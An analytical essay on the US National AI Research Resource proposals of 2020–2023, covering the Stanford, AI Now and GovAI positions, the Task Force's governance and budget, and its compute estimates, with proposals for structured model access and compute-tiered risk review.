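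That is also a good reply to the free-market critics whom Ho and colleagues addressed in the same article. These critics wanted companies to give academics credits without a government programme, which would have let the companies decide who received them. Ho and colleagues' own reply was the example of satellite images, which the US government sold for about $600 each until 2008. After the government made them free, researchers used them to study poverty, global warming and other subjects, and the estimated benefits were $3–4 billion a year. The example shows that free public resources can be valuable, though an image costs almost nothing to copy, while an hour on a GPU can serve only one user.

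The Task Force eventually chose a mix of public and commercial providers. Wald still wanted a gradual shift towards federal machines, as he explained in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Sarah Myers West, another signatory of the joint comment, remained sceptical after a pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

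### Who would use it, and what else the money could buy

Ho and colleagues wanted to open the resource first to principal investigators, the researchers whom a university allows to lead funded projects. Students could use it through them, and federal agencies could earn computing time by contributing data. Companies would have to wait, partly because Ho and colleagues saw no easy way to decide which of the more than 31 million small businesses in the United States did research. They also did not see commercial development as the kind of work in danger.

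Every eligible researcher would get a basic allocation without a full review, and those who needed more would compete for it. Compute Canada already worked this way. In 2021, 80 volunteer reviewers helped it assess about 650 requests for larger allocations in five months. Guaranteeing everyone a share partly addresses CSET's later concern that heavy users would take most of any public compute. But Ho and colleagues left the size of the basic allocation to a later study, so nobody could say what the whole scheme would cost.

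The AI Now Institute and Data & Society objected to the view of AI research behind these rules. They argued that the plan treated large datasets and large computers as central to the field, although lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups were doing much of the work on discrimination and surveillance. Ho and colleagues defined AI research broadly enough to include people who study AI's effects on society, and wanted principal investigators from all fields to qualify, but eligibility is of little benefit to a historian who needs no GPUs.

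The institutes proposed spending the money in other ways:

- scholarships for underrepresented students and for fields that study technology and society together
- fellowships that would place such researchers in federal agencies
- public forums where the communities most harmed by AI systems could influence their design and use
- more support for neglected research through the NSF's AI institutes, which would stop taking joint funding from companies

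CSET's survey gives this list some support, since its respondents put skilled people and grants ahead of compute. But CSET surveyed technical researchers, and the institutes' programme would have done little for any of them who needed to train or test a large model. The institutes also did not compare what each option would achieve for the same money, and Ho and colleagues never explained why computing should come before these other uses.

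The institutes also rejected the argument that the United States needed the resource to compete with China. They said companies used talk of a technological cold war to resist regulation. Ho and colleagues did not answer this objection. They accepted American leadership in AI as the premise of the legislation and designed the resource around it.

### Access to government data

Ho and colleagues spent much of their report on data, because the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records. Each agency has its own rules, and a researcher may have to negotiate with several agencies. Some census data is available only to researchers who get special clearance and visit a secure room, and applying takes at least six months.

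Ho and colleagues proposed sorting datasets by sensitivity. By default, researchers would have access to data that was already public, and they would apply project by project for anything more sensitive. The resource would start with low-risk data, such as satellite images, and add tax and veterans' records later. Researchers would work remotely in a monitored "data safe room" when using sensitive data that would lose much of its value if altered to protect privacy. They also advised against making the resource a federal agency, partly to avoid conflict with the Privacy Act.

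The AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the government to pause the project until it had solved the problems of privacy and ethics. They argued that even anonymous data can cause harm and that the European Union's planned rules for sharing government data had no working precedent. Ho and colleagues had a strong reply, since smaller systems for sharing such data already existed. The California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, creates a separate virtual machine for each project, admits only approved researchers, and blocks all outgoing connections. Medicare's administrators also gave researchers remote access to approved files. These examples do not prove that a national system linking many agencies would be safe, but they make a pause on the whole resource hard to justify, especially for computing that involves no government data. Stanford HAI's 2022 comment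 to the Task Force, *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*, endorsed the interim report's tiered approach to data.

### Ethics review and accountability

The two sides were closer on ethics review than their conclusions suggest. The institutes said that if the project went ahead, independent reviewers with enough resources should assess proposals and monitor how researchers used their access. They considered a statement of each research project's possible effects on society the bare minimum.

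Ho and colleagues proposed requiring an ethics statement only from researchers who asked for restricted data or for compute beyond the basic allocation. If someone later complained, managers could withdraw access for a clear and serious violation. Ho and colleagues argued that reviewing every project would be expensive, that research plans change after approval, and that government officials might use vague ethical standards to block work they disliked.

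This arrangement already linked larger amounts of compute to closer review, as GovAI would recommend in 2022, but for a different reason. Ho and colleagues chose the larger requests because those researchers would be filling in an application anyway, and did not claim that their projects were more dangerous. A small project with harmful aims could therefore begin without review by the resource, and university ethics boards often exempt AI research that uses existing data. Ho and colleagues recognised this gap and asked universities to consider filling it.

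They also accepted that more compute would not by itself make AI accountable. Their research cloud was "neither a tool of antitrust nor a certification body for ethical algorithms", though they expected it to help outsiders audit large models for bias and privacy violations. Such an audit depends on access to the model, and a company can ignore the result unless a regulator acts on it. The institutes could fairly ask why Congress should fund computing power before it had dealt with access and enforcement.

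The institutes warned that a company could take a model that academics had built with public compute and secretly put it to a different use. Ethics rules for the researchers would not bind the company. The Stanford plan might have increased this danger, because Ho and colleagues wanted the government to consider requiring researchers to share their code and other results openly. Sharing would help other scientists check the work but would also make it easier for companies to reuse. The Task Force later endorsed an ethics advisory board, which Wald welcomed. Such a board could withdraw a researcher's access to the machines, but it could not take back a model that the researcher had already published.

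## The US Task Force's plan for a National AI Research Resource, January 2023

The Task Force started work in June 2021. Besides Fei-Fei Li, its twelve members included Dan Stanzione, the director of a public supercomputing centre at the University of Texas, and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, which could expect to sell computing to the new resource. No member came from a civil rights group, although danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke at the meeting on privacy and civil liberties.

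Over eighteen months the Task Force held 11 public meetings and heard from 65 experts. Public interest fell as the plan took shape. The Task Force received 84 responses to its first request for comments, in 2021. In May 2022 the White House released the Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022) and asked for comments again in *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022). The second request received only 24 responses, and a public hearing that June, scheduled for two hours, ended after 55 minutes and eight speakers.

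The NAIRR Task Force published its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), on 24 January 2023. The Task Force concluded in one sentence that a national resource was feasible and advisable, and spent the rest of the report on how to build it. It did not compare computing with the scholarships and fellowships that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the government to fund instead.

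### Goals and users

The Task Force set four goals for the resource, which were to spur innovation, increase the diversity of people in AI research, improve the country's capacity for it, and advance trustworthy AI. It suggested measures for each goal, such as the number of start-ups that users found and the share of AI publications that deal with ethics. Many of these numbers would rise anyway as the field grew, so the Task Force wanted an outside evaluator to estimate what would have happened without the resource. None of the suggested measures covers independent tests of companies' models, the use of public compute that Heim and Anderljung cared about most.

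The main users would be researchers, teachers and students based in the United States, whether at universities, non-profits, federal laboratories, or state, local and tribal agencies. Ho and colleagues had seen no easy way to tell which small businesses did research. The Task Force's solution was to accept any small company that had already won a federal research grant for small businesses. Larger companies could have limited access for work in the public interest.

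### Who would run it

Several federal agencies fund AI research, and the Task Force feared that if one of them ran the resource alone, it would neglect researchers whom the others supported. It borrowed a model from the government's shared facilities for physics experiments, in which one agency looks after the core and others pay for the equipment around it. Four bodies would share the work:

- **The Steering Committee**, made up of deputy or assistant secretaries from the agencies involved, would set the strategy, approve the budget and choose which machines to include. The head of the National AI Initiative Office, part of the White House science office, would chair it.
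- **The National Science Foundation** would be the administrative home. A group of eight to ten officials there would select and supervise the operator.
- **The Operating Entity**, an organisation outside government such as a consortium of universities, would run the user website, hand out computing time and help users.
- **The resource providers**, which could be universities, federal laboratories or companies, would run the machines and supply the data and training.

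Congress would fund the Operating Entity through the NSF and the machines through the budgets of several agencies. This would give each agency a stake in the resource but make the supply of machines depend on several budgets every year. The Task Force recommended the NSF by majority opinion, not unanimously.

The Task Force had proposed in its interim report a board of governors that would include people from universities and companies. It later dropped the board because the Operating Entity might have received conflicting orders from the board and the Steering Committee. Under the final plan, outsiders would sit only on advisory bodies. Companies, like everyone else outside the federal government, would therefore have less formal power over the resource.

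The Task Force left the balance between public machines and commercial clouds to the competitions that would select the providers. It capped each award at $200 million, about 27% of the $750 million it wanted to commit in each round, so one cloud company could not take most of a round with a single award. The cap would not settle the AI Now Institute's objection, because several large companies could still win awards and researchers could still come to depend on their software.

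### How researchers would get computing time

Users would receive credits to spend on computing, storage or other services. A federal agency could include credits in a research grant, which would save a professor from applying twice. Each agency would have a limit that depended partly on how much AI research it supported and what it contributed to the resource.

Researchers could also apply to the Operating Entity, which would handle three kinds of request.

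| Request | Amount | Reviewer | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | About $1,000 of computing or storage, normally for one year | Operating Entity staff, in under two weeks | A simple form to confirm eligibility, with a description of the project |
| Research | Up to a cap that depends on capacity | A peer-review panel that meets every quarter | A proposal covering the work, its funding and the computing it needs |
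| Purchase | Extra time at the user's expense, if capacity allows | Not specified | Payment |

A start-up grant was meant to cover a class of students for one semester. Users who needed more than their free allocation, and organisations that did not otherwise qualify, could buy access. The director of the Operating Entity could hold back 5 to 10% of all resources for urgent needs such as a pandemic.

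The first two rows follow the Task Force's principle that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". A panel would judge whether the research was good and whether the applicant had asked for a sensible amount of computing. In the interim report, the Task Force had also wanted reviewers to consider whether a grant would broaden participation. The application rules contain no question about how a finished model could be misused, so they omit the risk review that GovAI had requested in June 2022.

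### Security, ethics and openness

The Task Force divided the resource into two zones, because rules strict enough for medical records would make a classroom exercise very slow. NAIRR-Open would hold open data and follow the practices of existing academic computing networks, with a single login for all machines. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as medical records, in closed systems run by a specialised provider. The Task Force expected only open data at launch, because the legal work for sensitive data would take longer.

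Both zones would follow the Five Safes, a framework from the United Kingdom for giving researchers access to sensitive data:

- **Safe projects:** someone reviews and approves each research project.
- **Safe people:** users sign security agreements and complete training, and the operator monitors their access.
- **Safe settings:** a central platform enforces the security rules.
- **Safe data:** the operator guards against leaks and against anyone identifying the people in a dataset.
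- **Safe outputs:** the operator checks what leaves the system.

This is a sensible way to protect data from careless or dishonest users, but it offers much less protection against a harmful model. A group in NAIRR-Open could train a harmful model on public text without exposing anyone's records, and the model would pass a check for leaked data.

The Task Force assigned questions of harm to an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members, including experts in privacy and civil rights. The Board would help write the criteria for judging proposals, evaluate whether people were using the resource ethically, and deal with complaints. But it would have to meet only twice a year, and it could not examine thousands of projects individually. It would also have no power to punish anyone, since the Operating Entity would define the rules and the procedure for violations.

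These provisions are looser than those in the interim report, which called for an ethics review of all research on the system and regular long-term checks on the results. In the final report, the Task Force asks for "criteria and mechanisms" but leaves their content to the operator. The attached draft bill is firmer. It would require a review process for applications and audits of the research, both covering the safety of AI systems that users developed. If Congress had passed that wording, the operator would have had a legal basis for asking about dangerous models, but the bill did not define what counted as dangerous.

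Outsiders could have followed the work through a public register of projects, which would name each team and describe its data, questions, methods and expected results. The draft bill would require an update at least every three months. The register would increase openness, since companies seldom announce their training runs in advance. However, the Task Force did not include the amount of compute in its list of entries, so a reader could learn that a group was training a language model without knowing how many chips it had.

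The Task Force also wanted researchers to release software and other products of federally funded work as open source. It made exceptions for small businesses and for protected data, but not for models that others could misuse. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society had warned that companies might take over what academics built with public compute, and this policy would have made that easier.

### The budget

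The Task Force estimated that the first six years would cost about $2.6 billion in 2022 dollars. The items in its table add up to $2.65 billion.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
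| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The government would commit the providers' share in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Each award would last six years, so once all three rounds were under way, a third of the machines would come up for replacement every two years. This would prevent the machines from all going out of date at once, a problem Etchemendy had raised as one of his objections to a public supercomputer centre.

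Less than half of each $750 million would buy hardware. The Task Force assumed that running a machine costs up to 20% of its purchase price each year, for staff, power and maintenance:

6 years × 20% = 120% of the purchase price

purchase share = 100 ÷ (100 + 120) ≈ 45%

Each round would therefore spend about $340 million on equipment and about $410 million on running it. This estimate is more realistic than the Summit comparison by Ho and colleagues, which left out electricity and staff. A top award of $200 million would include $90 million for the machine and $110 million for its operation.

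To find out how much computing researchers needed, the Task Force looked at what one federal agency, which it did not name, had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Researchers had asked for more time than the machines could offer, so it raised the figure to cover the unmet demand and arrived at just over $1 billion. That money would have served about 19,000 users:

$1 billion ÷ 19,000 users ≈ $53,000 per user over six years, or $53 million per 1,000 users

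The adjustment for unmet demand is hard to check because the Task Force put "oversubscription" at about 125%, which could mean that requests were 1.25 times the supply or that they exceeded it by 125%. The agency's actual spending would have been about $800 million in the first case and $450 million in the second. The Task Force also did not adjust for researchers who ask for more than they need because computing is free.

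It then raised the total because it expected AI research to keep growing, but did not say by how much. At $53 million per 1,000 users, the $2.25 billion for providers would serve about 42,000 people, a little over twice the number in the original sample.

### What the machines could do

The Task Force measured capacity in node-hours, where a node is a server with four GPUs, half as many as the servers in earlier examples. It wanted 48 to 60 million node-hours a year at first and 140 to 180 million at full capacity. If the GPUs ran day and night, the initial system would need about 22,000 to 27,000 of them and the full system about 64,000 to 82,000.

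It described two ways to share out the initial capacity. In one, 50,000 people would each get 1,000 node-hours a year, which is 50 million in total. In the other, 25,000 people would get the same amount, and the other half would go to 40 teams working on problems the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That implies:

(50 million − 25 million) ÷ 40 teams = 625,000 node-hours per team

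625,000 node-hours × 4 GPUs = 2.5 million GPU-hours per team

The figures for full capacity are three times as large and give the same answer. With 150 million node-hours, the resource could serve 150,000 people, or 75,000 people and 120 teams:

(150 million − 75 million) ÷ 120 teams = 625,000 node-hours per team

One team would need a thousand of these servers for 26 days. Each such project would use as much computing as 625 ordinary users, which is a lot for a programme meant to widen access. But if nobody received that much, the resource would not help the small group of academics with the most severe shortage.

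For everyone else, 1,000 node-hours would be generous. It equals six weeks of continuous use of a four-GPU server, while the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed typically had four GPUs for a few days per experiment. Even a start-up grant could have been useful. If the full system cost $375 million a year and delivered 140 to 180 million node-hours, each node-hour would cost $2.10 to $2.70, and $1,000 would buy roughly 370 to 480. Khandelwal and colleagues needed about 430 node-hours to train a language model with a billion weights on four A100s.

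The allowance for the largest projects was ample for copying GPT-3. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at six FLOP per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ weights × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

On A100s at 40% utilisation, 2.5 million GPU-hours would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much. The Task Force may have assumed older chips or left room for trial runs. A team with A100s could have matched the largest models of early 2022. But if the compute used to train such models kept doubling every ten months, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated, it would grow 28-fold in four years. By early 2026, one leading model would need about as much compute as twenty of these projects, and faster chips would make up only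 part of the difference.

The plan's schedule added to the delay. The Task Force wrote that full capacity would arrive near the end of the second year. Elsewhere it expected the first round of awards to supply only a third of that capacity, with the other rounds following at two-year intervals. The third round could hardly start before the fifth year, so full capacity seems more likely to arrive then or later than in the second year.

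### A machine for trillion-parameter models

The Task Force also called for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. It hoped to have this machine at launch, either by using an existing public supercomputer or by buying a new one. Without it, the resource might have consisted of many small clusters that no single project could combine to train a large model, because such training requires fast connections between all the chips.

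The number of weights is a poor specification for such a machine, since the compute also depends on how much text the model learns from. Trained on as much text as GPT-3, a trillion-weight model would take:

6 × 10¹² weights × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4 million GPU-hours on A100s

In 2022, however, researchers at Google's DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens for each weight. By that standard the same model would take:

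6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 280 million GPU-hours on A100s

The second run would use 70 million node-hours, more than the whole resource would offer in its first year. It would also exceed the reporting threshold that the US government set nine months later. The Task Force gave two existing models as examples of the trend, one from Google with 1.6 trillion weights and one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with 1.75 trillion. Both activate only some of their weights for each token, so they needed far less compute than their size suggests.

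At Summit's construction cost of roughly $5,600 per GPU, an award at the $90 million cap would buy about 16,000 GPUs. If they were as fast as A100s, they could finish the smaller run in about 11 days, but the larger one would take two years. The machine could therefore have trained a trillion-parameter model for experiments on how such systems behave, but not well enough to compete with industry's best.

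### Were the assumptions sound?

The budget would not cover the expected number of users. The Task Force assumed that the average user would need as much computing as a typical researcher on existing public machines, whose use cost $53,000 over six years. At that rate, 150,000 users would cost about $8 billion, three times the budget. The budget would be enough only if computing became much cheaper or most users needed much less of it than those researchers. Many students would need less, but the Task Force did not make that argument.

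The expected user base of 150,000 was probably too high as well. An analysis for the Task Force found about 405,000 researchers at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but fewer than 15,000 who had published five or more, less than a tenth of the expected user base. Many of the others use AI as a tool in medicine or physics and may never need a thousand hours on a GPU server. CSET's survey also suggests lower demand, since most respondents would have spent extra money on people first.

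The machines would have stayed busy even with fewer users, because the few researchers who held most of the GPUs in the survey by Lee and colleagues could easily have used any spare time. The average of 1,000 hours per person is best read as an illustration of the total, since actual use would have been far more uneven.

The prices are easier to defend. The budget implies a cost of 52 to 67 cents per GPU-hour, while the AWS estimate by Ho and colleagues is about $1.20 for an older chip. The Task Force could plausibly have reached its price if the government owned most of the machines. If it had rented everything from AWS at $1.20 an hour, the same money would have bought only about half the planned capacity.

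The Task Force also left inflation and any fall in GPU prices out of its budget. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, the trend that Heim and Anderljung reported, the second round of purchases would buy 1.7 times as much as the first, and the third round three times as much. Together, the three rounds would provide nearly twice the computing power they would at constant prices. This makes the budget look cautious, although a chip shortage could have raised prices instead.

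No plausible correction would have brought the resource close to industry's scale. In October 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* that Microsoft alone planned about $170 billion of capital spending that year. At that pace, the company would spend the resource's six-year budget in less than six days. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research because much of Microsoft's money pays for serving customers.

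### Getting started

The Task Force expected the programme to have its first users 21 months after the government launched it. The launch depended on Congress, and the draft bill would have authorised $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028. Even if the bill had passed, Congress would have needed to provide the money in separate spending laws.

To avoid a long wait, the Task Force suggested a pilot on machines the government already supported. The agencies involved would need some extra money and temporary management, but they could invite applications almost at once. President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023.

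## Proposals to attach model access and risk review to public computing, 2020–2022

The NAIRR Task Force planned to supply machines, datasets and training. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers proposed adding access for academics to study models that companies had already built, and a review of the dangers of models that academics might build with public money. Some of these researchers were also working out how governments could use compute to oversee AI companies. They supported public compute partly because this oversight would require people outside the companies to test the companies' claims.

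### Computing power for checking companies' claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that AI developers should make claims that other people can verify. An outsider should be able to check, for example, a company's claim that its model is fair or that training it took a certain amount of compute. The paper appeared a month after Etchemendy and Li called for a National Research Cloud. Its many co-authors included Girish Sastry and Markus Anderljung, who later helped develop the case for compute governance.

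Their chapter on hardware recommended security features for AI chips, more precise measurement of the compute that AI projects use, and much more government-funded computing for academics. It also suggested that cloud companies extend their existing Know Your Customer checks to cover AI misuse. The chapter therefore covered both public compute and compute governance, two years before GovAI wrote to the Task Force.

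Better measurement of computing power would help an auditor who suspected a company of hiding a project. If the company had far more computing power than its declared project used, the auditor could ask what the rest was used for. But developers had no standard way to measure how much computing a project used. Chips can do arithmetic at several levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so two companies could report the same number of operations for quite different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues suggested that at least one laboratory try a full account of the computing used in a single project, but they did not want to make such detailed reporting compulsory for everyone.

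They gave four examples of what academics could do with more compute:

- build open-source alternatives to commercial systems
- run copies of commercial models on their own machines, which might reveal problems that remote testing misses
- use AI programs to search other AI systems for failures and hidden biases
- repeat a company's training to check how much compute it had really needed

Repeating a company's training run is the most closely connected of the four to compute governance, because any rule based on training compute depends on companies reporting that compute honestly. It is also the hardest, since a full repeat costs about as much as the original. Researchers could perhaps repeat a small part of the run and extrapolate, but they would need the company's code.

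It was less clear how much compute the other kinds of checking would take. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that outside testers may not need to match the developer's resources, but assumed that more compute would generally help. That assumption is reasonable, but it is not enough to determine how much compute a government should buy. They preferred government funding to companies' donations of computing time, because a company may cut its programme when business is bad.

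*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) gave evidence that researchers can fail to learn enough about large models by studying small ones, which costs less. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, then a new AI company, asked language models of several sizes to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They gave the models the same written descriptions that earlier researchers had shown to people. The team believed that nobody should use a language model for this task, and chose it to show how a harmful ability can appear without anyone looking for it.

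They compared the results with COMPAS, a risk-scoring program already notorious for racial bias, and measured bias as a ratio:

bias ratio = share of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend ÷ the same share for white defendants

Each share covers only people who did not reoffend. An unbiased program would score 1, and COMPAS scored 1.92. The language models' ratio began to rise at around 12 billion weights. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, scored 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included it. It predicted reoffending with 63% accuracy, close to COMPAS's 66%.

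In early 2022 the largest language model that was free to download had 20 billion weights, while companies had announced models of 100 to 530 billion. A researcher limited to free models would have seen only the beginning of the rise in bias. The result covers only one task and one family of models, and Ganguli and colleagues warned that the data on defendants contain errors. Still, it is a good reason to let outsiders test the largest models.

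Ganguli and colleagues first recommended narrowing the gap in compute between companies and academia, and they named the NAIRR Task Force as one possible route. They argued that the cost was modest by the standards of big science, since the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build and training a leading language model cost between $1 million and $10 million. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of AI research, because physicists use a collider for decades, while a leading model is soon surpassed and a research programme needs many training runs. Ganguli and colleagues also wanted universities to have money to hire engineers, a priority that CSET's survey later supported.

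In a footnote, they conceded that giving more groups substantial compute could increase some risks, especially where safety depends on developers coordinating. They considered the added risk small because the number of companies building models with that much compute was growing anyway, and academics have much less reason to sell a model. But an academic group that publishes its model lets anyone deploy it. GovAI tried to address this problem later that year.

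### A public platform for studying models

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane predicted in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022) that companies would become less willing to let others download their large models. Researchers would instead have to send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI had announced an API for GPT-3 in June 2020, and by March 2021 the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, mostly for commercial uses.

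Developers had good reason to prefer this arrangement because it let them charge for each use, watch for abuse and block people who broke the rules, which they could not do once other people had copies. Academics had reason to accept it because even running a finished model takes engineers and equipment that many universities lack. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that scrutinising models suited academics, who are often more interested in how a system works than in getting impressive performance from it.

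Such research could be very cheap. As an example, they took a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 and estimated that it had used fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each, with answers of the same length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per thousand tokens, the cost would be:

10,000 × (20 + 20) tokens × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $24

They used $100 as a cautious upper limit. About 4,700 people a year were completing AI doctorates at US universities, so if a doctorate takes four years, there were around 19,000 students. Giving every student enough money for five such studies would cost:

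19,000 students × 5 studies × $100 = $9.5 million

Training Gopher, a language model that DeepMind developed in 2021, cost an estimated $9.2 million. The government could have paid for 95,000 small studies with roughly the same amount.

At $24 per study, $9.5 million would pay for about 20 studies for each of the 19,000 students. The number of students is uncertain. The NAIRR Task Force reported only 442 new computer science doctorates specialising in AI in North America in 2020, presumably because it used a narrower definition. A smaller number of students would make the proposal cheaper.

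The example applies only to research done by querying a model. A researcher studying how a change in the training data affects a model's bias must train at least two models and compare them, and API credits cannot replace the computing power needed for that. The calculation also leaves out the researchers' time, which would usually cost far more than $100.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the NAIRR build a platform through which researchers could study many models. The NAIRR would host some of them, including those that academics had trained with public compute, and companies could connect models that they preferred to keep on their own machines. Researchers could compare models, examine their internal workings and fine-tune them (train them a little further on new data). They could use their NAIRR compute budgets for all of this, even when a company hosted the model.

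This is a form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. Researchers would easily get access to most models but would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse. The platform's managers could restrict some requests and watch for suspicious activity, such as a user generating large amounts of political content.

Academics who trained a model with public compute could share it in the same way, so they would not have to choose between keeping a risky model to themselves and publishing it for everyone. Anderljung's position had shifted somewhat since 2020, when he and his co-authors on Brundage's report wanted public compute to support open-source alternatives to commercial systems.

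### Persuading companies to take part

Anderljung and colleagues expected that getting access to companies' models would be the hardest part. They hoped some companies would join to advance science, learn about flaws in their models or improve their reputation, since people are more likely to believe a safety claim that independent researchers have checked. The NAIRR could also pay companies and protect their intellectual property with strong cybersecurity.

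They proposed firmer measures for researchers and government agencies. The NAIRR could expect researchers who used its compute to make the resulting models available on the platform. Agencies could receive compute or data in return for providing access to their models, and the government could require access to its own most consequential systems.

Companies would take part voluntarily, however, so they could invite outside researchers when they expected a good result and decline when they suspected a serious flaw. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to Facebook and Twitter, which had recently given researchers ways to study their data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 after a change of owner, which shows how easily a company can withdraw voluntary access.

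Under one proposal, the NAIRR would first host models from academics, who have less to lose by sharing, and then approach companies and government agencies once it had shown that the platform worked. This was a sensible way to begin, but it would not have reached the most widely used models, which most needed outside scrutiny, until the second stage.

### More compute, more review

GovAI sent the proposal to the Task Force on 30 June 2022, the last day for comments on the interim report. In the submission, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) also requested tiered compute access, under which projects that received more compute would face stricter review. They thought the interim report protected sensitive data well but did too little about the risks of AI systems that researchers might create with the NAIRR's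 machines.

The proposals used compute as a proxy for a model's possible impact, for the same reasons as compute governance in general. The amount and quality of data matter too, but there was no agreed measure of quality. Judging a project by its stated purpose would also be unreliable, because people can use a model for other purposes. A drug discovery tool, for example, could help someone design a chemical weapon.

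Heim and Anderljung described the two ends of the scale, mostly as options for the NAIRR to consider.

| Stage | Small allocation | Very large allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | A description of the planned work and a signed promise to follow a code of conduct | A longer review, a plan for publication and use, and adherence to the AI Risk Management Framework, then in preparation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
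| During the project | Spot checks that researchers are using the compute as they said they would | Work to make the model accurate, fair, robust and interpretable, with outside audits or "red teams" that try to make it fail |
| Release | No requirement | Early access for a few dozen researchers, with rewards for finding flaws, or public access through an API with monitoring and filters |

A public facility is a convenient place to try such a rule. Its managers decide how much compute each project gets, so they know the amount before training starts. They can make review a condition of the grant and stop a project by withdrawing its compute. A regulator dealing with a private company would have to get the amount from the company or its cloud provider and would need a law to act on it.

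Heim and Anderljung did not propose specific thresholds. They suggested starting from some fraction of the compute that developers use for the final training run of a leading model. The figure would differ between fields, since a leading protein-folding model needs much less compute than a leading language model. Suppose the top tier had begun at one-tenth of the compute for the largest models of early 2022:

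0.1 × 8 × 10²³ FLOP = 8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 190,000 GPU-hours on A100s

Under the Task Force's later plan, an ordinary user would get 4,000 GPU-hours a year, about 2% of this threshold, and a team working at the scale of GPT-3 would get 2.5 million, about 13 times the threshold. Strict review would therefore have applied to roughly 40 teams at first and hardly any of the other 25,000 users. This makes the scheme look practical and partly answers Ho and colleagues' objection that reviewing every project would cost too much.

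A threshold set as a fraction of the frontier would rise as the largest training runs grew, however. If those runs kept doubling every ten months, one-tenth of the largest would have reached about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2026, twice what one of the GPT-3-scale teams could use. A project that needed strict review in 2022 would then need only a description and a signature, although its model would be just as capable. Relaxing review in this way makes sense if the aim is to catch abilities that nobody has seen before, but less sense if the worry is misuse, because a model that can write convincing propaganda can still do so after a better model appears.

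The size of an allocation is also a poor guide to the size of a model, since a group could use a large allocation to train either hundreds of small models or a single large one. A group that tested a company's model thoroughly would need a lot of compute, and might face the heaviest review even though it was creating no new model. The NAIRR could have avoided this by basing the tiers on the largest single training run in a project.

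Projects that use little compute can also be dangerous. Fine-tuning takes little compute because most of the model's abilities come from its earlier training. OpenAI charged only $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens. A specialised chemistry tool may also need far less compute than a language model. Heim and Anderljung suggested stricter rules for high-risk fields such as health care and biometric identification, which would cover some of these cases. Compute use would work better as one reason for closer review than as the only reason.

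### What the Task Force adopted

GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* briefly lists the four requests. The Task Force did not fully meet any of them in its final report of January 2023.

| GovAI's request | The Task Force's final plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build a platform for studying models through an API, with safeguards against misuse | A "data commons" where users share data, code and models, with free downloads of some models | Sharing adopted, controlled access left out |
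| Let researchers spend their compute budgets on models behind an API | Credits for computer time, data access or "other services" | Possible under the wording, but not mentioned |
| Encourage companies, academics and agencies to offer structured access | Companies could contribute models in return for use of the NAIRR, and researchers who shared data or code could get preferential access | Incentives adopted, structured access left out |
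| Review projects more strictly for risk as their compute increases | Fuller applications and peer review for larger requests | Link to size adopted, link to risk mostly left out |

The NAIRR Task Force listed GovAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had commented, but the overlap in the table is weak evidence that either one influenced the plan. Public computing centres commonly ask for more detail from applicants who request more computing time, as Compute Canada already did.

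The draft bill attached to the report came closer to GovAI's fourth request by calling for more scrutiny of applications according to the "value or type" of resources requested. An operator could have combined this with the bill's safety reviews and audits to create something like GovAI's tiers, but the bill did not require this. The Task Force also said only that the operator "should consider" NIST's framework when writing policies, whereas GovAI's Heim and Anderljung had suggested making the largest users follow it.

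The Task Force applied its open-source policy to risky models, which is the opposite of GovAI's advice for models that others could misuse. It could instead have given researchers controlled access to these models through systems like those it planned for medical records.

The plan also did little for the kind of checking Brundage and colleagues had in mind. The NAIRR Task Force named auditing, testing and AI safety as fields the resource could help, so a professor could have applied for compute to study a company's model, but would still have needed the company's permission or an ordinary paid account to use the model. The Task Force also planned to give researchers access to testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems, but it specified that the validation testbeds were not for "validating commercial products".

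### How the prediction turned out

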